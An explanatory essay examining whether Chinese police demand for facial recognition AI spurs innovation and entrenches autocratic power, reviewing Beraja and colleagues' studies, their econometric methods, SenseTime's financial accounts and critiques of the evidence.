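# Does state demand for surveillance speed up AI and concentrate power?

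## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Facial recognition software matches a face in an image or video to a stored identity, or to the same face in another image or video. Shops, banks and police forces use it. In China, public security agencies (the police and related bodies for domestic security, border control and stability maintenance) buy it from AI firms and run it on footage from street cameras. Each purchase is a procurement contract, in which a government body agrees to buy a good or service from a firm.

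Some economists argue that police surveillance contracts help the winning firms innovate, that the resulting technology helps the government stay in control, and that a government that stays in control keeps buying. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest statement and test of this cycle, "the loop" for short.

One contract in the economists' data dates from 29 August 2018, when a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in China's far north-east, hired an AI firm to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". *AI-tocracy* says the firm had to supply a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million individuals. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes the same contract as a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The count of images is more plausible,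 because Heilongjiang had about 32 million residents in 2020 and its biggest city about 10 million, so a city force with 30 million different people on file would cover nearly the whole province. Either way, the police gained a tool for finding people, and the firm gained revenue and, the economists infer, access to more faces than a retailer could easily supply.

### The links of the loop

An earlier version of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021) first set out the argument and gave two conditions for it. The new technology must raise a ruler's chance of keeping power, and the ruler's spending on it must produce innovation beyond the tools of repression. These conditions contain at least five separate claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

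1. Governments buy AI to control their populations. If they buy it mainly to catch burglars or direct traffic, the purchases may still help the industry, but fear of unrest does not drive them, and a government without that fear would buy about as much.
2. The purchases make the sellers more innovative. If inventive firms simply win more contracts, or would have written the same software anyway, the state is just another customer.
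3. The gain reaches products beyond policing. If it does not, the state still gets better tools and the loop can still turn, but only inside a surveillance industry. Commercial AI might even suffer from crowding out, the loss of other work when a firm moves staff and money to a government contract.
4. The technology reduces opposition. If it fails to, the police have been running an accidental industrial policy, with no political return.
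5. The government becomes harder to remove and goes on buying. If fewer people protest but the government is no safer, the technology has made the streets quieter without entrenchment, meaning a lasting fall in the chance that a government loses power or has to share it. And if the buying stops, so does the loop.

The conditions in this list are in tension. If unrest prompts the police to buy AI and the AI works, unrest falls, and so does the reason to buy more. For the loop to continue, demand must outlast the unrest that started it, perhaps because officials still fear the next protest or want each new generation of software.

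The 2021 version includes a diagram of the cycle and tests three of its links: from unrest to purchases, from purchases to political control, and from purchases to innovation. It does not test the link that would complete the cycle, in which the improved software makes the next round of control more effective. Evidence for all three tested links would therefore not show that the cycle feeds itself.

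Beraja and colleagues make a more modest claim than the word "AI-tocracy" suggests. They argue that AI contributes to China's political stability and that repression contributes to its AI industry, but they deny that either is the main cause of the other. They add that the ordinary drawbacks of autocracy could outweigh the effect.

### Why economists expected autocracies to innovate badly

An older and much larger literature covers those ordinary drawbacks and treats autocracy and innovation as a poor match, for two reasons. A ruler whom no court can check may seize a successful business, and people who expect that have less reason to build one. Rulers also have reason to fear new technology, because it can create rivals by giving people new fortunes and new ways to organise.

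In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) built a simple model of what they called the political replacement effect. Innovation often erodes incumbents' advantage, so incumbents who fear being replaced may block it, and economic development along with it. In the model, elites are unlikely to block development if they face strong political competition or have a very firm hold on power. The rulers who block it are those who have few competitors but still feel threatened.

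Under the older theory, a technology that made an insecure ruler secure would also remove the motive for blocking innovation, which leaves room for something like the loop. The risk of expropriation would remain, although Beraja and colleagues raise the possibility that a ruler who needs a steady supply of AI can more credibly promise not to expropriate its makers.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, applies the older view to the present. He argues that central direction can refine a known technology, but breakthroughs come from many independent attempts, most of which no planner would have chosen. In his account, licences, credit and contracts in today's China go to politically reliable conglomerates, while the most innovative firms tend to lack strong political connections. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large language models. Police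 contracts are among the benefits a state can give reliable firms. If Frey is right, procurement may therefore strengthen the firms least likely to find anything new, which would weaken the case for the loop.

Martin Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the findings do not contradict the evidence that democratic institutions help growth. They identify one way an autocracy may grow more than it otherwise would. This compares an autocracy that has the technology with the same autocracy without it, so it does not imply that autocracies innovate more or less than democracies.

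### Why AI might be an exception

The case for treating AI differently rests on two of its properties, the first of which is that it can make predictions. According to Beraja and colleagues, a ruler can use these to identify and track individuals, pick out those likely to join unrest, and shape behaviour with targeted rewards and penalties. Facial recognition is mostly useful for identifying and tracking people, but it could also deter protest if people stay at home because they expect the police to identify them.

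The other property is that AI learns from data, and states collect a great deal of it. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Facial recognition needs many views of the same faces, which a network of street cameras produces. In their 2022 study, Beraja and colleagues describe how a firm could use police video to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next. After delivering it to the police, the firm could use the same data or algorithm to build a product for shops that follows customers around the store.

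A government contract normally leaves a firm with less time for commercial work, because an engineer who spends the week on a police system cannot spend it on a product for shops. AI would differ because a trained algorithm can serve both customers at once. David Yang, one of the economists, speculated in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that this might explain why firms with data-rich contracts (police contracts from places with an above-median number of cameras per person) wrote more of both government and commercial software.

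AI may not be the only exception. Beraja and colleagues point to Soviet aerospace and to chemistry in imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments gained prestige or military strength from science and funded it generously. But the Soviet example also shows that success in a field a regime cares about need not spread to the next one. As Frey recounts, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik but then missed the computer revolution, despite building its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow.

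### Purchases, products and progress

How much any piece of evidence proves depends on three distinctions, the first of which is between a purchase and a subsidy. In a purchase, the agency pays for a working system. A subsidy is support without an equivalent return, such as a grant, a cheap loan or a tax break. Trade law separates the two less neatly. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* lists government purchases as financial contributions, alongside grants, loans and forgone taxes. An agency that knowingly overpays for a system is both buying it and subsidising the seller.

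China also subsidises AI firms that never work for the police, so the growth of the whole industry proves little about police demand. A police contract brings a firm money, data, a reputation and contacts with officials. If the firm benefits from the money, a grant would work as well and surveillance plays no special role. Surveillance matters in its own right if the firm benefits from the data, which a grant could not replace.

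Having more products is also different from having better technology. Both *AI-tocracy* and the 2022 study measure innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that firms register with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They sort the products by intended customer and classify those made for private customers as commercial. A firm that adapts one matching algorithm for shops and then for offices adds two products to the count without improving the algorithm. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as generally "micro-inventions", a term from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, and do not claim that each one advances the technological frontier. They also find that firms with more registered software have higher market values, so the products are probably worth something. Still, a software count leaves out quality just as a patent count does, and Frey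 reports that Chinese officials who tried to raise patent counts ended up with registries full of low-value filings.

Last, progress in facial recognition is not the same as progress in what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The studies often use "AI innovation" to mean software from facial recognition firms. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the extra work on facial recognition displaced work on other kinds of AI or work outside AI. If a boom in facial recognition drew engineers away from language models, every link of the loop could hold while AI progress as a whole slowed.

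### How the studies compare cases

Comparing one police department before and after it buys a system would show very little about the effect of the purchase, because much else changes in the meantime. The studies use a few standard methods to account for those other changes.

Suppose a town opens a car park beside a café, and the café's daily sales rise from 200 cups to 230. Over the same months, sales at a similar café across town rise from 200 to 210. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an effect of 20 cups a day. This works only if sales at both cafés would have grown by the same amount without the car park.

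Sales at the two cafés might have grown by different amounts even without the car park, because the first café also hired a better barista that spring. Triple differences deals with this by adding a third comparison, here between drivers and walkers. A car park should bring in drivers, whereas better coffee should appeal to both groups. Suppose the first café gained 22 cups from drivers and 8 from walkers, a gap of 14, while the other gained 5 from each, a gap of zero. The estimate then falls from 20 cups to 14. In the 2022 study, Beraja and colleagues compare firms before and after a first police contract, firms that win contracts at different times, and contracts that come with much or little surveillance video.

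An event study lines cases up by time from an event instead of by calendar date. If ten cafés get car parks in ten different months, an economist can plot their average monthly sales from three months before each opening to a year after. A rise that begins at the opening suggests that the car park caused it, whereas an earlier start suggests another cause. For AI firms, the event is the first contract. A flat trend before the contract is reassuring but doesn't prove that the contract caused later growth, since a firm might bid for police work just when it is about to expand anyway.

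An instrument is useful when the supposed cause is correlated with other things that could affect the outcome. People who go to the gym may sleep better, but they also differ from other people in many other ways. If a gym mails free passes to randomly chosen households, the passes change how often people exercise and have no other obvious effect on sleep. If the passes lead to two more visits a week and ten more minutes of sleep a night, each weekly visit adds about five minutes of sleep a night. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues predict local unrest with an instrument that combines local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The method fails if the weather affects police purchases other than through unrest, for instance by damaging the local economy, so they also check that their results hold when they control for local income and government revenue.

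Many of the results are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. If the men in a town average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, about two thirds of them are between 169 and 183 cm tall. That two-thirds share doesn't hold when a few extreme cases dominate, as they do with unrest. Beraja and colleagues count an average of 2.4 events per quarter in each prefecture, the administrative level between province and county, with a standard deviation of 18.5. A rise of "one standard deviation" in unrest therefore means 18 or 19 extra events in three months, more than almost any prefecture sees in an ordinary quarter.

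## How much have Chinese security agencies spent on AI, and which firms were paid?

China does not publish how much its security agencies spend on AI. The public security heading in its national budget covers officers and vehicles as well as software. The firms that sell the systems are a better guide. One of them, SenseTime, has published detailed accounts since 2021, which imply that Chinese cities spent at most about RMB11.4 billion (US$1.65 billion) in 2020 on computer vision software, which interprets images and video and includes facial recognition. Police forces accounted for an unknown part of that.

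### What the police buy

*Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) dates Skynet, a national network of street cameras, to 2005, and its successor Sharp Eyes, the first of the two to use AI, to 2015. Many cities also have "Safe City" (or "Peaceful City") projects, which Liyanage describes as part of larger "smart city" systems that also manage traffic and public services. A city can therefore buy one platform that both finds suspects and detects traffic jams, which makes it hard to say how much it spent on surveillance.

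Surveillance cameras came before the AI that analyzes their footage. Cameras only record, although in 2017 the Chinese magazine *People's Weekly* compared 50,000 of them to 50,000 police officers who never sleep. No police force has enough staff to watch millions of video feeds, a problem that AI could solve. Software that picks out faces makes the existing cameras more useful, so each new camera adds to the demand for software.

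In Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, the police bought more than facial recognition. Liyanage cites Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered an app used by the Xinjiang police and found that it exchanges data with a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. She also cites accounts of the police collecting blood samples, locations and travel histories. A count of facial recognition contracts would miss much of this. There is no reliable figure that separates spending on AI from spending on the checkpoints, police stations and extra officers that made up the rest of the build-up.

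Estimates of the number of cameras vary enormously, partly because they count different things. The smallest estimate is also the most reliable. Beraja and colleagues used government procurement records to count 755,134 surveillance cameras and 1,899 facial recognition contracts for 2014. These figures leave out anything bought privately or in secret, and they don't show how much was spent.

*People's Weekly* put the number of Skynet cameras at 20 million in 2017. Liyanage also gives that number for the launch in 2005, which is hard to believe because the records for 2014 show so few cameras. She says China now has more than 500 million security cameras, or about one for every three people. A total that large almost certainly includes cameras in shops, offices and homes, most of which the police cannot watch live.

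### Who gets the money

SenseTime's city customers are mainly municipal governments and their departments. The company explained in the *Financial Information* chapter of its 2021 share prospectus that it sells its city software mostly to systems integrators, contractors that combine the software with cameras, servers and installation and deliver the package to the city. A public contract may therefore name the integrator instead of the AI firm, and most of its price may be for hardware.

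Figures in the prospectus give an upper limit for the software part. Its *Summary* cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that SenseTime was China's largest seller of computer vision software for city management in 2020, with 12% of software revenue. SenseTime's revenue from city customers that year was RMB1,369 million. If all of it had come from software sold in China, the whole market would have been worth 1,369 ÷ 0.12, or about RMB11.4 billion. The true figure must be lower, because SenseTime's city revenue also included hardware and sales abroad.

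Frost & Sullivan valued China's computer vision software market at RMB16.7 billion in 2020, so cities could have been buying as much as two thirds of it, enough for government demand to have shaped the industry. But the estimate covers every city use, not only policing. SenseTime attributed its growth partly to demand for traffic management in 2019, and partly to city services and emergency response in 2020. SenseTime was raising money from foreign investors and already had a subsidiary under US sanctions, so it had reason to talk about traffic instead of policing, but there is no reason to think it invented the traffic work.

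The ceiling applies only to what software firms earned from Chinese cities. It also leaves out cameras, servers, cabling and the integrators' own fees, which may have cost cities more than the software did.

The market leader had only 12%, so many other firms must have shared the money. Liyanage describes two other facial recognition companies, Megvii and CloudWalk, as selling platforms for running whole cities, and says CloudWalk's is tied into public security systems. Yitu, another competitor, tried to list on Shanghai's Star Market but withdrew, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Unicorn SenseTime Files for Hong Kong IPO*, so investors never got the regular accounts a listing would have required.

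Hikvision, which makes cameras as well as software, is far bigger than any of them. It spent RMB11.75 billion on research in 2025, or 12.7% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about RMB92.5 billion, 18 times SenseTime's that year. Its main domestic business has three groups, which serve public bodies, large enterprises and smaller businesses. Hikvision told shareholders in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that overseas sales and newer product lines had together overtaken all three for the first time, so Chinese public bodies must have provided less than half of its revenue that year, and probably much less.

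### SenseTime's accounts

SenseTime grew out of a university laboratory in Hong Kong in 2014. It reported its sales to cities under the heading "Smart City" until 2022 and gave only an upper limit for 2023. The table combines figures from SenseTime's prospectus, *Annual Report 2022*, *Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2025*.

| Year | Revenue (RMB million) | Smart City revenue (RMB million) | Smart City share | Loss for the year (RMB million) |
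|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,853 | 530 | 29% | 3,433 |
| 2019 | 3,027 | 1,271 | 42% | 4,968 |
| 2020 | 3,446 | 1,369 | 40% | 12,158 |
| 2021 | 4,700 | about 2,140 | 46% | 17,177 |
| 2022 | 3,809 | 1,096 | 29% | 6,093 |
| 2023 | 3,406 | under 341 | under 10% | 6,495 |
| 2024 | 3,772 | not reported separately | – | 4,307 |
| 2025 | 5,015 | not reported separately | – | 1,782 |

SenseTime's reported losses from before it listed overstate how much it was losing. It had to count its investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew whenever the company's valuation rose, and that growth was recorded as a loss. In 2020 this accounted for RMB10.6 billion of the RMB12.2 billion loss. Excluding that and the shares SenseTime gave its staff, the loss was RMB708 million. The later losses came mostly from its operations, which lost more than RMB6.5 billion in each of 2022 and 2023.

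### Could police money have paid for the research?

Between January 2018 and June 2021, SenseTime spent RMB6.99 billion on research and development, nearly two thirds of it on staff. Its Smart City business brought in RMB3.96 billion of revenue over the same period, so on these figures alone, cities could have paid for more than half of the research.

But a firm first has to pay for the servers and installation it sells with its software, and what remains is its gross profit. If Smart City had the same gross margin as the rest of the company in each period, its gross profit was about RMB2.56 billion. That would cover 37% of research spending, assuming none of it went on sales staff or management.

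At the end of June 2021, Smart City customers also still owed SenseTime RMB2.16 billion, more than half of everything it had sold them since the start of 2018. They had therefore paid about RMB1.8 billion. On the same assumption about margins, the direct costs of serving them were about RMB1.4 billion, which leaves about RMB0.4 billion in cash, or 6% of SenseTime's research spending. This figure is rough because it ignores sales tax, any bills from before 2018, and the money SenseTime still owed its own suppliers. The police share would be smaller, because these customers also included other city departments.

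Investors provided far more. SenseTime raised a net RMB29.3 billion from financing over the same period, more than four times what it spent on research. Most of this came from shareholders and some from bank loans. According to Yicai Global, the Japanese investment group SoftBank held 14.9% of the company before it listed, and the e-commerce company Alibaba held 7.6%. SenseTime planned to spend 60% of the money raised by its listing on more research.

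Police contracts could still have funded research indirectly, if investors put money into SenseTime because they expected cities to keep buying. The accounts cannot rule this out. But investors had other reasons for optimism, since SenseTime earned more from businesses than from cities in 2020 and also sold software to phone makers and carmakers.

SenseTime is atypical because few AI firms could raise so much money. A small firm with a single police contract and no famous backers might have relied on that contract for most of its research budget. Hikvision spends about an eighth of its revenue on research, whereas SenseTime spent three quarters in 2025. A firm like Hikvision can plausibly pay for its research out of sales, including sales to the police.

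### Other support from the state

Police contracts are not the only government money that could explain a firm's growth.

Between January 2018 and June 2021, SenseTime reported RMB0.94 billion of "other income", mainly research grants and refunds of value-added tax. This equalled 13% of its research spending and was more than twice the estimated cash left over from city contracts. The tax refund is especially hard to separate from procurement because it is a fixed percentage of revenue from software that the firm wrote itself. A firm that sells such software to the police therefore gets a bigger refund without an extra application.

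The grants did not depend on police work. SenseTime's other income dipped in 2023, when it cut back its city business, but had recovered by 2025. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports other income of RMB432 million and attributes that year's increase to government grants.

Government venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, are a much larger source of money. They have invested US$912 billion across all industries over a decade, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. If only a tenth of that went to AI firms of all kinds, it would be about US$9 billion a year, more than five times the ceiling for city spending on computer vision software in 2020.

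*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of its four authors with the research on the loop, found that government funds invest in a wider range of places than private funds do. They also back firms that look weaker at the time of the investment but then grow faster than the firms private funds choose. Private investors often follow, particularly when the firm looked weak and a government fund from its home town invested in it directly. Of the AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71% got the government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief on the study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

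Local officials may know things about local firms that distant investors do not, which would make their investment a useful signal. Or officials may help the firms they have invested in, including by giving them contracts. Local governments often manage the funds and also buy surveillance systems. Suppose a city's fund buys a stake in a firm in March, private investors follow, the city's police hire the firm in June, and the firm releases five new products the next year. The fund's investment, the private money and the police contract could each explain the new products. Even if the funds help firms grow, the Stanford brief leaves open whether the resulting innovation is worth the funds' cost.

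AVCJ's *China AI player SenseTime files for Hong Kong IPO* lists two state-backed investors, the China Structural Reform Fund and Shanghai International Group, among SenseTime's shareholders with stakes of between 1% and 2%. Some of the money counted as venture capital in SenseTime's accounts therefore also came from the state.

### Unpaid bills and the retreat from city contracts

Cities were slow to pay from the start, and they became slower. In 2018 SenseTime waited an average of 203 days for its city customers to pay and 138 days for its other customers. By the first half of 2021 the wait had reached 490 days for cities and 208 for the others. In the four months after June 2021, city customers settled only 3.4% of the bills they had outstanding at the end of that month, while the others settled 21.1%. SenseTime blamed the pandemic, which had diverted city budgets, and slow approval procedures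 in the public sector.

A firm that installs a system and waits 16 months to be paid is in effect lending to its customer. SenseTime also bought equipment from other suppliers on behalf of some public and private customers and waited for them to repay it. At the end of 2019, these customers owed it more than RMB2 billion for this equipment. In 2020, SenseTime decided to cut back on such purchases.

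In 2022 the central government let cities pay for digital systems with special bonds, which local governments issue to fund particular projects. SenseTime added 22 cities that year, bringing its total to 162, but its Smart City revenue fell by 48.8%. The company said that the pandemic had delayed projects and that it had chosen to focus on its best customers and on cash flow.

Its revenue per city had already been falling, from about RMB27 million in 2019 to about RMB15 million in 2021 and RMB7 million in 2022. Later customers may have been smaller cities, or cities may pay a large sum when they install a system and much less afterwards. The second explanation would matter for the loop, which depends on governments continuing to buy after the first installation.

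SenseTime deliberately shrank the business further in 2023. It also admitted that it might never collect much of what customers of all kinds owed it, and recorded RMB3.5 billion of losses on unpaid bills and similar assets across 2022 and 2023, more than its Smart City revenue for 2021 and 2022. At the end of 2025 customers still owed it RMB5.9 billion, of which RMB3.3 billion dated from before 2023, when cities were among its main customers. SenseTime said the old debts were hard to collect because customers in the public sector, or dependent on it, "face budget constraints".

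These figures show that local governments were short of money, but not that the police stopped wanting AI. SenseTime dropped customers who paid late, and other firms may have replaced it. Hikvision's shift towards overseas sales and new products is consistent with weak demand in China, although its domestic figures also include private customers.

Since then the decline appears to have stopped. SenseTime now reports its remaining city work as part of a wider computer vision business, which also serves companies and foreign customers. That business's revenue grew 3.4% in 2025, to RMB1,083 million, which the company attributed to recovering demand in China and growth abroad. It rose another 13.9% in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinas SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing*. But the whole business had about half as much revenue in 2025 as Smart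 City alone had in 2021. By mid-2026 generative AI made up nearly 80% of SenseTime's revenue, and the company made its first profit since listing because of gains on its investments in other AI firms.

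## Does access to police data help firms build commercial AI?

City contracts left SenseTime with too little cash to pay for much of its research. If police work helped firms like it innovate, it probably did so in some other way, most likely by giving them data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja and colleagues count a police contract as data-rich if it came from a place with many cameras per person. Firms whose first police contract was data-rich released about two more commercial products over the next three years than firms whose first was not. It is less clear that data caused the difference, because the economists could not see what data any firm received.

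### How police data could help or hurt commercial work

Beraja and colleagues start from a firm that makes software for both the government and private customers. They write its output of each kind as a function of its inputs:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Here q_c is the amount of commercial software and q_g is the amount of government software. F_c and F_g are production functions, which give the output produced from a set of inputs.

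| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_g | Government data that comes with the contract | Police video from street cameras |
| d_p | Private data | Photos that the firm buys or collects |
| s | Other inputs that serve both kinds of software at once | Tools for managing large datasets |
| n_c, n_g | Inputs that serve only one kind at a time | An engineer's week |
| X | Characteristics of the firm | Its underlying productivity |
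| C | Characteristics of the contract other than its data | The political connections it brings |

Both equations include both kinds of data because the firm can use each kind to make either type of software. The law or technical barriers might stop the firm from reusing police video in a commercial product, but the model applies equally well if the firm reuses an algorithm it trained on the video.

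Now take two identical firms whose contracts differ only in how much data they bring. The effect of the extra data on commercial output is the sum of four terms:

Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

The term ∂F_c/∂d_g, the direct benefit of more data, is positive. The term with d_p is negative if the firm replaces private data with police data. The term with s is positive if the firm gets better at handling large datasets by working with one. The term with n_c is negative if there is crowding out.

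Suppose the extra police video lets a firm develop four new commercial products, and better data management lets it develop one more. The firm also loses one product because it stops buying private photos, and two because it moves engineers to the police system. The net effect is a gain of two commercial products. If moving the engineers had lost it six products instead, the net effect would have been a loss of two. The theory doesn't determine which case is more realistic, so finding the sign of the effect requires data.

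### The firms, contracts and software

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, including specialists such as Yitu and AI units inside conglomerates such as the search company Baidu. They looked for these firms in 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019. Public security agencies, which here include some "smart city" and urban management offices as well as the police, issued 410,510 of the contracts.

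They report 28,023 public security contracts with facial recognition firms, but this number probably includes contracts from other agencies. The appendix to a January 2022 draft by Beraja and colleagues lists only 10,677 from public security agencies and 15,523 from others, such as schools and banks.

In all, 1,095 of the firms won at least one government contract. According to the article's main table, 919 of them won their first contract from a public security agency. The table classes 387 of those contracts as data-rich and 532 as data-scarce, meaning they came from places with a below-median number of cameras per person. The draft's appendix again gives much smaller numbers: 308 first contracts from public security agencies, of which 137 were data-rich and 103 data-scarce. The difference matters because a few unusual firms can sway an average across 240 firms much more easily than one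 across 919. The economists have posted their data and code, so an outsider could check which count is right.

The study used records of the software each firm had registered with the government. A check against Megvii's share prospectus found that the records included all 103 releases listed there.

The records don't list a product's intended customer. The economists therefore labelled 13,000 products by hand and used most of them to train a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text in sequence, to sort the unlabelled products into government, commercial and general software. On labelled products held back from training, the model identified the intended customer with a median accuracy of 72%, and the software's function with 98%.

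Beraja and colleagues' draft lists the words that the model most associates with each category, and these suggest where some of the errors come from. The words for government software include both halves of Hikvision's Chinese name, so the model's prediction of the customer depends partly on the manufacturer. The words for commercial software include "mobile phone", "app" and "mobile game", and some products described this way may have little to do with recognising faces.

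### What happened after a police contract

Beraja and colleagues carry out their triple-differences comparison by estimating this equation:

y_it = Σ_T β1_T × T_it × Data_i + Σ_T β2_T × T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

The outcome y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it marks how many half-years the firm is from its first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. α_t absorbs anything that affects all firms in the same half-year, such as a new national AI policy, γ_i absorbs permanent differences between firms, and ε_it is the remaining variation. The β2 coefficients give the rise in output after a data-scarce contract, and the β1 coefficients give the extra rise after a data-rich one.

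The table shows the estimates, in numbers of products.

| Time since first police contract | Commercial: rise after data-scarce contract | Commercial: extra rise after data-rich contract | Government: rise after data-scarce contract | Government: extra rise after data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same half-year | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
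| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones. Beraja and colleagues put this difference at 20.2% of the level before the contract. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The gap was only half a product at 18 months, so the result depends heavily on the third year.

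Government software rose by an extra 2.9 products, or 51.9%. That percentage implies that firms had about 5.6 government products before the contract, but the article's table of firm characteristics gives an average of 7.8, which would make the increase 37%.

Output of both government and commercial software rose, so crowding out did not outweigh the benefits. The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to explain the commercial increase. If all the extra products were for the government, the classifier would have had to mislabel 39% of them (1.9 of every 4.8) as commercial. Beraja and colleagues say the classifier is very accurate with government software and tends to put doubtful commercial products in the general category. They get similar results when they count a product as commercial only if the classifier's confidence is at least 70%, and when they leave out minor upgrades.

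Commercial output rose by 5.8 products after data-scarce contracts, which gave firms little police video, and by 7.7 after data-rich ones. The richer data therefore accounts for 1.9 of those 7.7 products, or about a quarter.

The 5.8 is much less reliable than the 1.9, so it is weak evidence that police contracts account for the other three quarters too. It comes from comparing firms that have recently won a first police contract with firms that won theirs at other times. Firms may have bid for police work when they were about to expand anyway. The timing is also suspicious, because firms released almost one extra commercial product in the same half-year as the contract, when they had barely had time to train anything on police video.

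Comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts removes these problems if they affect both groups of firms equally. Even if police contracts caused the whole 5.8, they could have done so through money, reputation or contacts as easily as through data.

### Did the firms get more data?

The number of cameras per person is a proxy for the data that a firm is assumed to receive. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, finds this measure puzzling in an earlier draft. She imagines that Harbin, a city of 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras and that Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing would count as richer in data because it has more cameras per person, although Harbin has twice as many cameras and films far more people. She had expected the measure to be the number of cameras multiplied by the population, perhaps adjusted for the area they cover.

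Beraja and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a dense camera network records the same face many times, which makes for better training data. They get similar results using the total number of cameras. That answers part of the objection, but neither version accounts for how many different people the cameras film.

According to the appendix by Beraja and colleagues, places that issued data-rich first contracts had on average 75 times as many cameras per person as places that issued data-scarce ones. Yet firms' commercial output rose by only about a third more after data-rich contracts (1.9 on top of 5.8). One possible explanation is that extra video soon stops being useful. Another is that the most valuable data may be photos from the national identity card system, which police forces have whether or not they own many cameras. In that case, data-scarce contracts also give firms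 plenty of data, and a quarter is too low an estimate of what data contributes. But the same numbers are also consistent with data contributing very little and firms growing after police contracts for other reasons.

Some firms may never have handled police video because they supplied their software through other companies. Megvii and SenseTime dealt mostly with systems integrators in their city business, according to AVCJ's *AI risk watching the watchers*. The procurement records may therefore miss some of the firms that supplied the software.

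Bombardini also asks whether the government restricts what firms can do with its data. Company policies could restrict it too. Megvii (2022) promises to keep personal information only for as long as the purpose requires. A firm that applied such a rule to police video would have to delete the video after the job, though it could perhaps keep the algorithm. The economists' model allows for firms reusing algorithms this way, but their estimates can't distinguish a firm that does so from one whose engineers learned a lot from building a large system.

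Bombardini points out that commercial releases also rose as soon as government releases did. If firms were adapting police technology for shops, they would probably finish the police system first and the commercial version some months later.

### Were the winners better firms?

From the start, firms that won data-rich contracts differed from those that won data-scarce ones. On average, they were two and a half years older and had already released 27 products, compared with 21. They also had more capital, averaging US$35.3 million against US$19.9 million, although a few giant firms dominate these averages and the gap in capital could easily be due to chance.

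A footnote by Beraja and colleagues has the capitalisation figures the other way round from the table it cites, at US$13 million for firms with data-rich contracts and US$61 million for firms with data-scarce ones. The mismatch is in both the January 2022 draft and the version the journal posted that August. The footnote's figures are probably left over from an earlier draft.

The mistake matters because one of the economists' arguments depends on the footnote. They also tried a different definition, counting any police contract as data-rich and any other government contract as data-scarce, and again found that commercial output rose more after data-rich contracts. They argue that better firms can't explain both results, because police contracts went to better-capitalised firms while data-rich police contracts went to worse-capitalised ones. If the table is right, better-capitalised firms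 won the data-rich contracts under both definitions, so better firms could explain both results.

The researchers' other checks don't depend on the footnote. Their estimates hardly change when they allow firms to grow at different rates according to their age, capitalisation, funding rounds and earlier output. The two groups' output also did not differ significantly in the two years before the contract. The small differences suggest that the future winners of data-rich contracts were growing slightly more slowly than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if police forces had picked fast-growing firms.

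Bombardini raises the possibility that police forces with many cameras are good at picking promising firms. None of this evidence rules that out, because a firm's past output need not show how promising it is. These police forces also had more firms to choose from, since Beraja and colleagues find that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids. They take this as a sign that firms value the data, but it could equally mean that firms like to work for big, rich cities. One way around the problem is to study contracts that police forces issued after unrest, which firms could not easily have planned for.

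### Could something else in the contract explain the gain?

A data-rich contract might also bring more money, prestige or useful contacts than a data-scarce one. Beraja and colleagues test several such explanations:

- **Capital and local markets.** They control for the value of the contract and for local income per person, since a firm that works in a rich city may find more private customers there.
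- **Tasks.** Police forces with many cameras may ask for different work. The economists measure how far the wording of each contract differs from that of contracts with other agencies, and control for that as well.
- **Reputation.** Winning a police contract may impress investors and customers. The economists therefore look at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, so that one more should impress people less.
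- **Connections.** They leave out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, where political contacts are worth most, and then contracts from a firm's home province, where it probably has the most friends.

The gain from data-rich contracts remains significant each time. Money is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially as the average contract was no larger in places with high surveillance spending than elsewhere. Reputation is harder to rule out, because provincial or national agencies issued 42% of data-rich first contracts but only 27% of data-scarce ones, according to the appendix by Beraja and colleagues. A contract with a provincial police headquarters is probably a better advertisement than one with a small city's force, and the controls the economists describe do not include the level of the agency.

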